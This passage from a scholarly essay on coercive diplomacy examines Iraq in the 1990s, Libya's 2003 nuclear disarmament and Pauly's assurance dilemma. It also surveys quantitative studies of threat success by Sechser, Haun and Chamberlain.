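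The crisis of August 1996 ended less clearly. Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish safe haven in the north at the request of one Kurdish faction and captured the city of Irbil. The United States fired 44 cruise missiles at targets about 400 miles south of the fighting and extended the southern no-fly zone. Iraqi troops left Irbil within days, and Jakobsen counts this as one of his five lasting successes. Alterman does not think the missiles made them leave. By then the troops had killed or arrested members of the Iraqi opposition and ended the CIA's significant operations in the area, so they had probably done what they came for.

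Alterman thinks Saddam learned from these encounters to obstruct the inspectors, wait to see how strongly the Security Council reacted, and retreat when punishment seemed close. Scott Ritter, one of the inspectors, claimed that Washington stopped at least seven inspections between November 1997 and August 1998 to avoid a crisis. If so, the American government itself doubted that it cared enough to enforce its demands. In November 1998 Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors only after American bombers had taken off. When the chief inspector reported the next month that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors did not return for almost four years.

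The relative motivation of the two sides had therefore changed over one long dispute. Alterman concludes that coercive diplomacy works best in the short term, when the coercer's will is strongest and the target has had little time to study its habits. The sanctions on Iraq may even have reduced Saddam's reasons to comply. His government profited from the black markets they created, and the suffering of Iraqi civilians turned foreign opinion against the coalition.

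In December 1998 the Clinton administration openly made regime change central to its Iraq policy. Saddam could then expect the United States to keep trying to overthrow him whether or not he admitted inspectors. In the formula, this raises a towards p. If a equals p, (p − a)H is zero, and even a devastating threat gives the target no reason to comply.

American motivation was much stronger in 2002–03, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second Bush administration made specific demands, set a limited time for compliance and had a large army to back its threat. Iraq complied only in part, and the United States invaded. The failure is consistent with Jakobsen's theory because the policy lacked inducements and credible assurances. It is also consistent with George's, since Saddam had to trust a government that wanted to remove him, and disarming could have left him less able to resist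 it. The threat could not have been much more credible, so a lack of American resolve does not explain the failure well.

### How scholars' choices change the success rate

Jakobsen counts five lasting successes in 37 rounds, or 14 per cent: Haiti, Bosnia in 1995, Kosovo, Irbil and Libya. A reader who agreed with Jentleson and Whytock about Haiti, with Art and Cronin's book about Kosovo and with Alterman about Irbil would count only Bosnia and Libya, or 5 per cent. Adding Jakobsen's ten temporary successes to all five lasting ones would instead give a rate of 41 per cent for the same 37 rounds.

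Dividing crises into rounds lowers the success rate, because a coercer that fails twice before it succeeds has one success in three attempts. Jakobsen's 21 rounds over aggression come from eight conflicts. He counts four lasting successes, which is a rate of four in 21 by round but four in eight by conflict. Harvey divides crises further and finds 18 encounters in Bosnia between 1993 and 1995, though he includes deterrence. He argues that a single crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, can contain both failures and successes.

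The coercer's aim is sometimes unclear too. Jakobsen counts the nuclear dispute with North Korea, which led to an agreement in 1994, as a temporary success for the United States. William Drennan, in Art and Cronin's book, argues that North Korea successfully coerced the United States. Robert Gallucci, who took part in the negotiations, defended the agreement at the U.S. Institute of Peace briefing, while admitting that it helps a bureaucrat to have low standards of success. He said that the aim was to stop North Korea's public nuclear programme and that many American officials had always expected some cheating.

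Some attempts may not have been meant to persuade the target. According to Norton, Art accepts that a government may issue demands to show its own public that it has tried everything before going to war. Critics suspected the Bush administration of doing this in 2003. A government that has already decided to fight can also reasonably make a sincere attempt that has little chance of working, since success would avoid a war. Counting such attempts as ordinary failures makes coercive diplomacy look less effective than it would be for a government that hoped to avoid force.

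The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) drew on a much larger set of more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018 and found that American efforts succeeded as often as they failed, a higher rate than Art's 20 per cent. This set presumably includes many smaller disputes. A government cannot use either figure to estimate how likely its next threat is to work, because both averages combine demands as different as moving some artillery and giving up power.

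### Can a strong threat replace motivation?

George advised coercers to study how a particular opponent saw its stakes. Jakobsen's ideal policy requires less knowledge of the opponent. He assumes that the target is highly committed and asks what could make it comply anyway. Høigaard (2017), in *Give Coercive Diplomacy a Chance?*, writes that this shifts attention to the coercer's ability and power to hurt, because information about an adversary's motives is often unavailable during a crisis.

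Haiti shows that a believable threat of swift defeat can make such a target comply, if the case counts as coercive diplomacy. But few opponents are as easy to defeat. Jakobsen acknowledges that guerrillas and terrorists offer few targets for air strikes, and that governments could not use force to stop the weapons programmes among his cases quickly and with few losses. In such cases the coercer cannot credibly threaten to take what it wants by force, so the target's motivation still matters.

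The coercer's motivation also remains important in Jakobsen's account. He blames most failures on Western governments, which often lacked the will or the ability to threaten force as his policy requires. That will is part of what George meant by motivation. Jakobsen expects Western governments to coerce aggressors effectively in distant conflicts only when military success and low casualties are likely. Even a government with little at stake could be expected to act under those conditions.

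Jakobsen clearly thinks the size of the demand matters, although it is not among the four elements of the ideal policy. He writes that American demands for regime change made success next to impossible against the Taliban and Saddam Hussein. Somalia also suggests that larger demands are harder to achieve. Threats and limited force temporarily stopped interference with relief supplies there in 1992 and early 1993, but failed later in 1993, when the coalition wanted the clans to disarm and hand over power. The larger demand may not be the whole explanation, because the coalition had also dropped its inducements and assurances, as happened in Kosovo.

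*Assumption #2* (Borghard 2021) argues that American coercion often fails because policymakers overlook the asymmetry of interests between the United States and its target, and recommends threatening force only when important American interests are at stake. Jakobsen's account of the years after 2001 suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. Few opponents could doubt American resolve over terrorism and weapons of mass destruction once the Taliban and Saddam had fallen. But the strong motivation that made Western threats more credible also led Western leaders to demand more. They tended to see these disputes as zero-sum, and their demands gave opponents little incentive to comply.

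## Libya from 1980 to 2003: threats, demands and assurances

Libya was an exception among these later disputes. In December 2003, when American leaders were intensely worried about weapons of mass destruction, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes without a war. He had ruled since 1969 and had defied every American president since Jimmy Carter. Because he led Libya throughout, the case is useful for studying what changed just before the country complied.

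### Sanctions, air strikes and Lockerbie

Qaddafi began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970, at first for prestige and to offset Israel's. China, Pakistan and India each refused to sell him a bomb. Libya joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in July 1980 it came under safeguards, which allow inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check civilian nuclear sites. Pauly (2025), in *They Will Laugh at Us*, dates the coercion over Libya's nuclear programme from 1980, although American sanctions were not yet explicitly linked to the programme.

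The United States was more concerned about terrorism. President Reagan banned imports of Libyan crude oil in 1982 and froze Libyan assets in January 1986. Libya found other customers. Jentleson and Whytock report that Italy's share of Libyan oil exports rose from 19 per cent in 1980 to 33 per cent in 1987.

On 5 April 1986 Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, killing three people. Ten days later American aircraft attacked terrorist camps, military sites and one of Qaddafi's homes. George and Simons called the result ambiguous, but Jentleson and Whytock consider it a failure, citing State Department reports that ranked Libya the third most active state sponsor of terrorism in both 1987 and 1988. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In September 1989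 another bomb killed 171 people on a French airliner over Niger.

The air strikes also gave Qaddafi a new reason to want nuclear weapons. He had relied on the Soviet Union for protection and now saw that he could not. Afterwards he said that the Arabs needed the atomic bomb to defend themselves. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar who interviewed Libyan officials, concluded that the strikes strengthened the regime's commitment to its nuclear project. In George's terms, the strikes had increased Libya's motivation to resist.

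In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. They demanded that Libya surrender the men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and end all support for terrorism. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them in 1993.

Early in 1992 Qaddafi tentatively approached the United States through two former American officials and seemed flexible about Lockerbie and his weapons. But the victims' families had become a powerful lobby. Gary Hart, a former senator and one of the intermediaries, said the State Department refused to talk until Libya handed over the suspects. In 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear programme. It turned to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology, and in 1997 ordered 20 centrifuges for enriching uranium and most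 of the parts for another 200.

### From the Lockerbie trial to disarmament

By 1997 many African and Arab governments wanted an end to the UN sanctions, and Washington doubted it could maintain them. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to have the sanctions suspended if Libya surrendered the suspects for trial before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Separate American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Qaddafi feared that his opponents would use the trial to bring down his government. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and President Nelson Mandela of South Africa assured him that this would not happen, and the suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999.

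Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration put Lockerbie first, however, and suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared leaks during the presidential election.

The Bush administration resumed talks with Libya in October 2001. Its negotiator, William Burns, found the Libyans reluctant to discuss nuclear matters and worried about hidden American aims. He told them that Washington had no interest in changing their regime. At about the same time, Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

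Early in 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya was willing to discuss its weapons. Negotiations began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, but made little progress. As late as September Qaddafi angrily denied having such weapons. In October the CIA and MI6 intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, and removed five containers of centrifuge equipment bound for Libya. They privately told the Libyans about the seizure a few days later. Libya then admitted a team of American and British experts, though it still claimed that its nuclear work was peaceful.

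In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of their nuclear programme. During a second visit by the experts in early December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over designs for a warhead. Days later American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for new assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him and promised a positive response if he clearly admitted having the programmes and renounced them. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up the programmes.

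### Did the invasion of Iraq frighten Qaddafi into complying?

President Bush and Vice-President Dick Cheney credited American force for the decision. In his 2004 campaign speeches, Cheney stressed that Libya made its announcement only five days after Saddam's capture.

Qaddafi was afraid. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush had warned, through the Algerian president, that if Libya did not get rid of its weapons, he would destroy them and everything else. After the invasion of Iraq, graffiti in Tripoli read "Today, Saddam. Tomorrow, Qaddafi." An American official told Jentleson and Whytock that nobody could dismiss the "demonstration effect" of Iraq and Afghanistan.

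But the order of events contradicts Cheney's version. The Libyans had surrendered the warhead designs before the Americans found Saddam, and his capture made Qaddafi hesitate over an agreement that was almost complete. The invasion itself is a more plausible cause. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of the same book, Pauly himself accepts that the war made Qaddafi more willing to explore concessions. Libya's overtures of 1992 and 1999 show that Qaddafi was interested in a deal before the invasion, but they do not show that he would have gone through with one, since he bought more nuclear equipment after both. Yet he was still importing it in October 2003, six months after Baghdad fell, so fear of invasion does not seem to have been enough.

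Most participants had reasons to favour a particular explanation. Bush was running for re-election while the war in Iraq was going badly, and Indyk was defending talks he had led. Qaddafi told Blair that he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington, so Libyan claims that the decision was voluntary deserve little weight.

### Jentleson and Whytock's account

Jentleson and Whytock think military force contributed to the outcome but was probably not the most important cause. They judge the coercer's strategy by three criteria. Proportionality means that the coercer demands no more than its limited means can achieve. They consider the step from demanding policy change to demanding regime change (a Type C demand) the crucial threshold. Reciprocity means that both sides understand which concessions will earn which rewards. Coercive credibility means that the target believes refusal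 will have consequences. They apply these criteria to three periods and also consider conditions inside Libya.

| | 1981–88 | 1989–98 | 1999–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | no, Reagan wanted Qaddafi gone | yes | yes |
| Reciprocity | no | no | yes |
| Coercive credibility | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions in Libya | helped Qaddafi resist | made him more vulnerable | favoured cooperation |
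| Result | failure | mixed | success |

Jentleson and Whytock write that the idea of asymmetry of motivation treats the target as more than an object of pressure but does not explain where the asymmetry comes from. They look for the explanation inside the target, starting with the leader's wish to stay in power. Influential groups can act as "circuit breakers" that block outside pressure when compliance would hurt them, or as "transmission belts" that pass it on when compliance would help them.

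In the 1980s Qaddafi's revolutionary committees suppressed his opponents and supported violent movements abroad. By the 1990s his position was weaker. Economic output fell by 30 per cent in 1993, and that year he put down a coup attempt and arrested some 2,000 people. Fighting with Islamist groups killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998.

In 1998 Qaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West. The officials seeking investment particularly wanted American companies to return, because much of Libya's oil industry depended on American technology. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that the company had resorted to reconditioning parts from junkyards.

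This approach also reduces the circularity in George's theory. A researcher can use economic figures and disputes among officials to estimate a government's motivation without first looking at whether it complied. But the approach does not explain the timing of Libya's nuclear decisions very well. Libya revived its nuclear programme during the economic crisis and ordered the enrichment plant about three years after Qaddafi had sided with the reformers. Its oil revenue had also recovered, from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. Domestic pressure explains well why Qaddafi wanted the sanctions lifted, but not why he gave up the nuclear programme in 2003 rather than earlier.

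### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Pauly argues that Qaddafi kept refusing because he expected the United States to punish him even if he complied. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) had already developed the general theory, in which a coercer has to convince the target that it will be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies. The assurance dilemma is that actions which make the threat more believable can make the promise less believable. For example, an army on the border shows that an attack is possible, but it will still be there after the target has disarmed. In the earlier formula, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while a rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the threat becomes more credible but less effective.

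This promise differs from ordinary reassurance because, as the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains, the coercer wants the target to believe the threat and so does not claim to be harmless. Pauly also gives the example of the WannaCry virus, which locked the files on 230,000 computers in 2017. The hackers demanded $300 to $600 to release each victim's files. Victims had little reason to believe that paying would work, and only about 300 had paid a week later.

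In *When Do Threats Work?*, his book's introduction, Pauly identifies three sources of this distrust and a remedy for each. One source is that a coercer may tie the same punishment to several demands, so meeting only one brings the target no relief. The August 1998 offer removed this problem by linking the UN sanctions to Lockerbie and the American sanctions to Libya's weapons, which allowed Qaddafi to settle one dispute at a time.

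The target of coercion may also be bargaining with people who cannot stop others from punishing it. In 2003 Bush entrusted the talks to the CIA to keep them secret. His officials did not tell John Bolton, a senior State Department official whose uncompromising views the Libyans knew. They also kept the talks from Israel, which might have demanded harsher terms or bombed Libya. Before the first three-way meeting in Geneva, a British official sent the arriving Libyans to another room because Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, had walked in to breakfast.

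A target may also fear that a confession will give the coercer new grounds for attack. Qaddafi told his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." The Americans and British reduced this fear by revealing how much they already knew, and the Libyans admitted more after each disclosure. They also kept the seizure of the *BBC China* quiet, although Bolton, who did not know about the talks, had planned a press conference. Seif al-Islam later said this discretion persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext to attack.

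The table gives Pauly's ratings of how Libya saw the threats and assurances. The last column covers only nuclear concessions, so it leaves out the surrender of the Lockerbie suspects.

| Date | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | low | low | not rated | no |
| 1986 | high | high | low | no |
| 1995 | high | high | low | no |
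| 1998 | high | medium | low | no |
| 2001 | higher | high | low | no |
| March 2003 | higher | higher | lower | no |
| December 2003 | higher | higher | high | yes |

Pauly blames only some of the failures on poor assurance. He thinks that until 1986 Libya did not believe the threats, and that from then until 1998 the demand was too large. Washington wanted Qaddafi out of power, and no assurance could make that acceptable to him. Assurance became relevant only after Washington dropped this aim and had to convince him that it had.

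The most informative comparison is between March and December 2003, when the ratings of the threat stayed the same and only the rating of the assurance changed. But the seizure of the *BBC China* also came between these dates. Besides reassuring Qaddafi, it proved that American and British intelligence had penetrated his supply network. He could no longer expect to build a bomb in secret, so he had less reason to keep a programme that was likely to fail. Pauly also acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how the Libyans interpreted the signals than of the efforts to send them, and he rated the assurances knowing when Qaddafi had complied.

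A different problem with the earlier ratings is that Libya may have made no nuclear concessions in 1999 and 2001 partly because Washington was not pressing hard for them. American negotiators concentrated on Lockerbie in those years and did not take up Libya's reported offer to end its weapons programmes.

Iran is a difficult case for the claim that assurance is always necessary. Pauly accepts that Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003 under American threats, even though nobody had tried to assure it, but he argues that the concession was only partial and that a target will accept a weaker assurance to avoid a more severe punishment. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any concession under a severe threat could then count as a response to a weak assurance.

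### What this does to the motivation thesis

George's theory explains well why a nuclear bargain with Libya became possible once Washington stopped trying to remove Qaddafi. But the smaller demand was not enough to secure one. By Pauly's dating, Qaddafi held out on the nuclear issue for another five years. Jentleson and Whytock think Washington had given up on regime change by 1991, when the first President Bush suspended covert efforts to overthrow Qaddafi, which would mean Qaddafi held out for about twelve years.

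A favourable asymmetry of motivation was not enough either. After the attacks of September 2001, Qaddafi could hardly doubt that the United States cared strongly about weapons of mass destruction, yet he responded by offering help against terrorism while expanding his nuclear programme. Nothing in the record suggests that he changed his mind between March and December 2003 about which side cared more.

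But assurance and motivation are difficult to separate in this case. Qaddafi wanted nuclear weapons partly to protect himself from an American attack, so believable American promises would have reduced his motivation to keep the programme. In the formula, assurance can therefore lower V as well as a. George could have accommodated this, since he included clear terms of settlement among his conditions partly to protect a target from new demands. Pauly adds an explanation of why strengthening a threat may undermine that protection.

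Pauly applies the same argument to the Cuban missile crisis. He considers Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba more important than the secret offer to remove missiles from Turkey. According to two historians who used Soviet archives, Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which did not mention the missiles in Turkey. This weakens the idea that Khrushchev needed the larger concession on Turkey. It is less useful for distinguishing Pauly's view from George's, because George also counted the promise not to invade as a concession by Kennedy.

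### After Qaddafi's overthrow

At first both sides kept the bargain. Libya shipped out the equipment it had bought from Khan, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That June, Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other, but the United States never put such a promise in writing.

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and other countries intervened in Libya's civil war, saying they wanted to protect civilians, and their air power helped the rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Pauly regards this as a breach of the 2003 assurances. Burns thought Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. The bargain hardly came up in the White House discussions before the intervention. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince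 countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

Other governments drew that lesson in public. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had used promises of security to disarm Libya before attacking it. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, contrasted Qaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give way. Both governments had an interest in making this argument. Libya's fate cannot explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons, since it had already tested them in 2006 and 2009.

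Iran nevertheless agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly attributes this partly to new assurances. The Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from those over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and legislation limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. Israel had also decided against attacking on its own. This suggests that a broken promise to one government does not prevent others from accepting similar promises, at least when the coercer works to make them credible. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement, which gave Iran's leaders a reason of their own to distrust the next American offer.

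## What large datasets and experiments on people show

The case studies make it plausible that motivation matters, but cannot show how much. George and Simons had only seven cases for their eight conditions, and the scholars who judged the threats and motives in later crises knew how those crises had ended. Large datasets can reduce both problems, because a researcher with a hundred or more threats can compare many cases that differ in one respect, and can set the rules for recording them before counting the results. In experiments on people, researchers can go further and decide what each participant stands to lose.

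### The disputes that never become crises

Adding more cases does not remove selection effects, the distortions that arise when the cases we can observe are not a random sample of all possible cases. In 100 hypothetical disputes where a strong state wants something from a weaker one, many of the weaker states would guess what is coming and give way quietly before anyone openly threatens them. The numbers in the table are invented.

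| | Targets that care little | Targets that care a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 60 | 40 |
| Target gives way before any open threat | 50 | 5 |
| Open threats | 10 | 35 |
| Target gives way to the open threat | 2 | 7 |
| Success rate of open threats | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all targets that gave way | 87% | 30% |

A historian who could see only the 45 open threats would conclude that motivation made no difference, although it mattered a great deal across all 100 disputes. The ten weakly motivated targets that held out until an open threat were not typical of their group. Perhaps they thought the coercer was bluffing or expected help from an ally, and whatever had kept them from yielding earlier kept most of them from yielding to the threat. The historian would also underestimate how well pressure works, since only nine of the 45 open threats succeeded, while 64 of the 100 targets gave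 way.

In work on deterrence on behalf of a third country, James Fearon showed that selection can even reverse a relationship. If the third country has a powerful ally, potential attackers know about the alliance before any crisis begins. Those with little at stake stay away, so those that go ahead are unusually determined. Among the crises that do occur, alliances will therefore tend to accompany failures of deterrence, even though they prevented other crises. Sechser (2011) points out in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that the same reasoning applies to threats of force in general.

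George's cases include only attempts at coercive diplomacy. Levy warns that if leaders made those attempts partly because they believed they were more motivated than their opponent, motivation had already influenced which cases George could compare.

Leaders also choose between coercion and war, which narrows the sample further. According to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, American leaders find coercion attractive mainly when an issue is not vital to national security. In seven of 30 crises with much weaker states between 1950 and 2011, they chose to take what they wanted by force. If governments go to war over the issues they care about most and ignore those they care about least, they will mostly attempt coercion over issues they care about moderately. When the coercer's motivation varies little from case to case, even a strong effect will be hard to detect.

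### Sechser's 210 threats

Todd Sechser built his dataset because the two collections researchers used most were not designed for studying threats. One lists 1,881 militarised disputes between 1918 and 2001, many of them minor incidents such as airspace violations, and the other lists 435 international crises. Both leave out encounters that never led to military action or a greater danger of war. They may therefore miss the most successful threats, which the target obeys at once, and threats that the target ignores. Only 124 of the disputes and 117 of the crises match a threat in Sechser's collection.

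Sechser found 210 threats between November 1918 and 2001. To qualify, a threat had to involve one state demanding that another change something material and threatening military force if it refused. He excluded threats against rebels and terrorists, threats made during a war and demands that were only implied. He also excluded demands that the target accept what the coercer had already seized, since the target could comply by doing nothing. He kept threats that now look insincere, because leaders at the time could not be sure they were.

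He counted a threat as successful if the target complied in full without being forced to. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41.4 per cent) succeeded. Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait counts as a failed threat followed by a military victory.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
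| Only the coercer has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer mobilises or displays its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such display | 48 | 12.5% |
| Coercer is a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Coercer is not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

The differences in the first three pairs are unlikely to be due to chance, while the difference between democracies and other states is negligible. The result for military spending is the most surprising, because stronger coercers did worse. This contradicts the idea that superior force makes threats work, and it is what we would expect if powerful states often threaten weaker ones over matters the weaker states care about more.

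But the dataset cannot confirm that interpretation, because none of its eleven variables records how much either side cared. The closest is the type of issue, which was territory in 123 of the threats and the target's leadership in 23. Sechser's comparisons cover power, displays of force and type of government, but not the issue in dispute.

The result may also be due to selection. A state that spends less than its target takes a large risk by threatening it, and will usually do so only if it has some other advantage, such as caring more about the issue or facing a target that is busy elsewhere. The 47 threats by weaker coercers therefore probably had an unusually good chance of success.

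Sechser's bargaining model explains the pattern without any difference in motivation. In the earlier example with tough and weak targets, the coercer makes the larger, riskier demand if it thinks the chance of a tough target is below

(W − T) / (C + W)

where W and T are what a war would cost the weak and the tough target, and C is what it would cost the coercer. With the earlier costs of 30, 10 and 20, the threshold is 20/50, or 40 per cent. If every initial estimate of toughness between zero and 100 per cent is equally likely, the coercer makes the risky demand 40 per cent of the time. When it does so, its average estimate that the target is tough is 20 per cent, so its threats fail 8 per cent of the time overall.

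Now suppose that the coercer becomes more powerful. In a war, the weak target would lose 45, the tough one 15 and the coercer only 10. The threshold rises to 30/55, or about 55 per cent, and the failure rate to about 15 per cent. The stronger coercer fails nearly twice as often because it can risk a larger demand. It still does better on average than before, so a low success rate need not be a sign of bad judgement.

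### Fear of the next demand

A target that expects further demands has a reason to resist the first one. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that a coercer could make up for the damage that conceding does to the target's reputation by asking for less or offering a side payment, but that powerful states tend to underestimate this damage and so offer too little. The paper's historical evidence is one case, the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939, which shows how the mechanism could work but not how often it does.

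In a later and larger test, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found support for the idea that targets give way more readily when they do not expect future challenges. This idea resembles the problem of assurance that Pauly (2025) studied in Libya and elsewhere in *The art of coercion*, although Pauly is concerned mainly with punishment for the behaviour already in dispute.

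Fear of later demands makes motivation harder to measure. A target that cares little about a disputed island or policy may still care a great deal about what it would have to surrender next if it conceded. A researcher who looked only at the disputed issue would underestimate what the target believed it had at stake.

### Haun's 116 unequal crises

Phil Haun thinks the present demand usually explains more than the fear of future ones. For his dissertation, he collected 116 cases between 1918 and 2003 in which a great power could threaten a weaker state's survival but the weaker state could not threaten the great power's. Coercion succeeded in just over half of the crises, a higher rate than Sechser's, but Haun includes limited force as well as threats.

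He tested his explanations with ordered probit regressions, which estimate how the features of a case change the chances of outcomes ranked from worst to best. He concluded that a target with the means to resist probably will if it thinks conceding would endanger the state, the ruling regime or the leader. He found that fears about broken promises mattered less because great powers had largely overcome them by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, exchanging concessions step by step and making it less embarrassing for the target's leaders to give way.

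This conflicts with Sechser's account, but the findings are partly compatible. If great powers need coalitions and outside guarantors to reassure their targets, fear of future demands must be a serious obstacle when those measures are missing. A demand that endangers the target's survival also often does so because of what could follow. Finland would have survived the loss of a naval base, but it might have been less able to defend itself afterwards.

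Haun's later book, *Coercion, Survival, and War*, illustrates his argument with the last days before the ground war in Kuwait. According to the book, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet proposal that gave his army 21 days to leave. President Bush instead demanded withdrawal within 48 hours, which would have meant abandoning heavy weapons and prepared defences, and Saddam refused. Both sets of terms required Iraq to give up Kuwait, but Haun thinks the second would have left Iraq's southern border exposed and encouraged a revolt at home. If he is right, the way a target must comply can raise the stakes as much as the demand itself.

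The episode also shows why counting failures can mislead. American leaders feared that Saddam would accept the terms, which would let his best troops escape destruction. A refusal under these conditions is weak evidence about whether coercion could have worked.

Haun's rule has exceptions. Czechoslovakia gave up homeland territory to Germany under threat, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania did so to the Soviet Union. His explanation allows for a target that has no means of resisting, but a scholar could sometimes use that condition to explain away a concession afterwards.

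Haun comes closer than Sechser to measuring the target's stakes, since an observer can see whether a demand concerns homeland territory or a change of regime. It is harder to tell whether a leader expected to lose power at home by conceding. Haun's cases also provide little evidence about the coercer's stakes. He writes that the powerful state's interests in such conflicts are limited by definition, because its survival is never in danger, so his sample leaves out most of the variation in relative motivation that George's theory is about. But many of the weaker states conceded, which suggests that having more at stake does not guarantee resistance.

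### Are cheap threats less convincing?

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States has reduced the sacrifices of using force so much that its threats are poor evidence of its motivation. It relies on volunteers, private contractors, allies, drones and precision air power, and borrows to fund its wars. It may therefore threaten to bomb over matters it hardly cares about, and the target learns little from the threat about whether the United States would keep fighting.

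The earlier example of a coercer with an even chance of success helps to explain this. If force costs 20, the coercer will use it only when its stake is above 40. If new technology reduces the cost to 5, a stake above 10 is enough. The threat of an air raid becomes easier to believe, but the target can infer less from it about the coercer's stake. If an occupation would cost 40, the coercer would attempt it only with a stake above 80. A target that can survive the raid will hold out, because the threat gives it no reason to think the coercer's stake is that large.

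Chamberlain examined 19 American attempts to make an opponent act. By her count, 55 per cent of the 11 Cold War attempts succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the eight later ones. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, calculates a p-value of 0.198 for this difference. If the underlying success rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

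He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, is supposed to have threatened China with nuclear weapons in May 1953 to end the Korean War. Dulles spoke to India's prime minister, who denied passing on any threat, and China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
- American ships moved into the Mediterranean in 1970 while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser thinks that Washington mainly wanted to keep the Soviet Union out, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
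- American aircraft bombed Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, and North Vietnam then signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier.

Without these cases the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent and the difference almost disappears. Sechser admits that all three are ambiguous. Haun, for example, counts the Syrian withdrawal as a success for coercion, partly because he thinks Syria feared for its air force. The sample is so small that a few debatable judgements like these can decide the result.

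Sechser also questions the theory. If fighting really required little sacrifice from the United States, its opponents would have little reason to doubt its staying power. He thinks they doubt it because they know a long ground war would still require a large sacrifice. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi did not need a costly signal to learn the limits of American resolve. On this view, American efforts to avoid casualties reveal that American motivation is weak.

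In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a display of force succeeded four times as often as those without one, which fits the idea that costly signals help. But a government is more likely to mobilise when it cares about the outcome, and mobilising also prepares it to fight, so the higher success rate could come from its motivation or readiness rather than from the signal. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' verbal threats and military mobilisations since 1970. Its results also cast doubt on the standard theories of costly signals.

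### Proxies for motivation

None of these studies measures the difference between what the two sides believed they had at stake.

| Study | Cases | Closest measure of stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 threats, 1918–2001 | type of issue | stronger coercers succeed less often |
| Haun | 116 unequal crises, 1918–2003 | danger to the target's survival | targets usually resist demands that endanger it |
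| Chamberlain | 19 American attempts | how costly force is for the coercer | more successes in the Cold War, but the difference could be chance |

Researchers use proxies for motivation because they can record them for hundreds of cases, but a proxy can be a very poor measure in a particular dispute. Territory is usually important, yet in 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an uninhabited islet of almost no material value. Distance from home should reduce a state's interest, but Britain sent a fleet some 8,000 miles to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982. Leaders care greatly about the survival of their regime, though some will accept exile, as the Haitian officers did.

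These errors usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. They can also make an effect appear where there is none, if the proxy influences outcomes in some other way. For example, a nearby coercer may succeed because it can invade easily rather than because it cares more.

Even with good records of what leaders believed, it would be hard to separate the effect of motivation from that of perceived risk. Levy suggests that a highly motivated leader may unconsciously play down the risks of an action he wants to take. A low estimate of the danger may then be a result of strong motivation, even though it looks like an independent reason for refusing a demand.

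### Why giving something up is harder than going without

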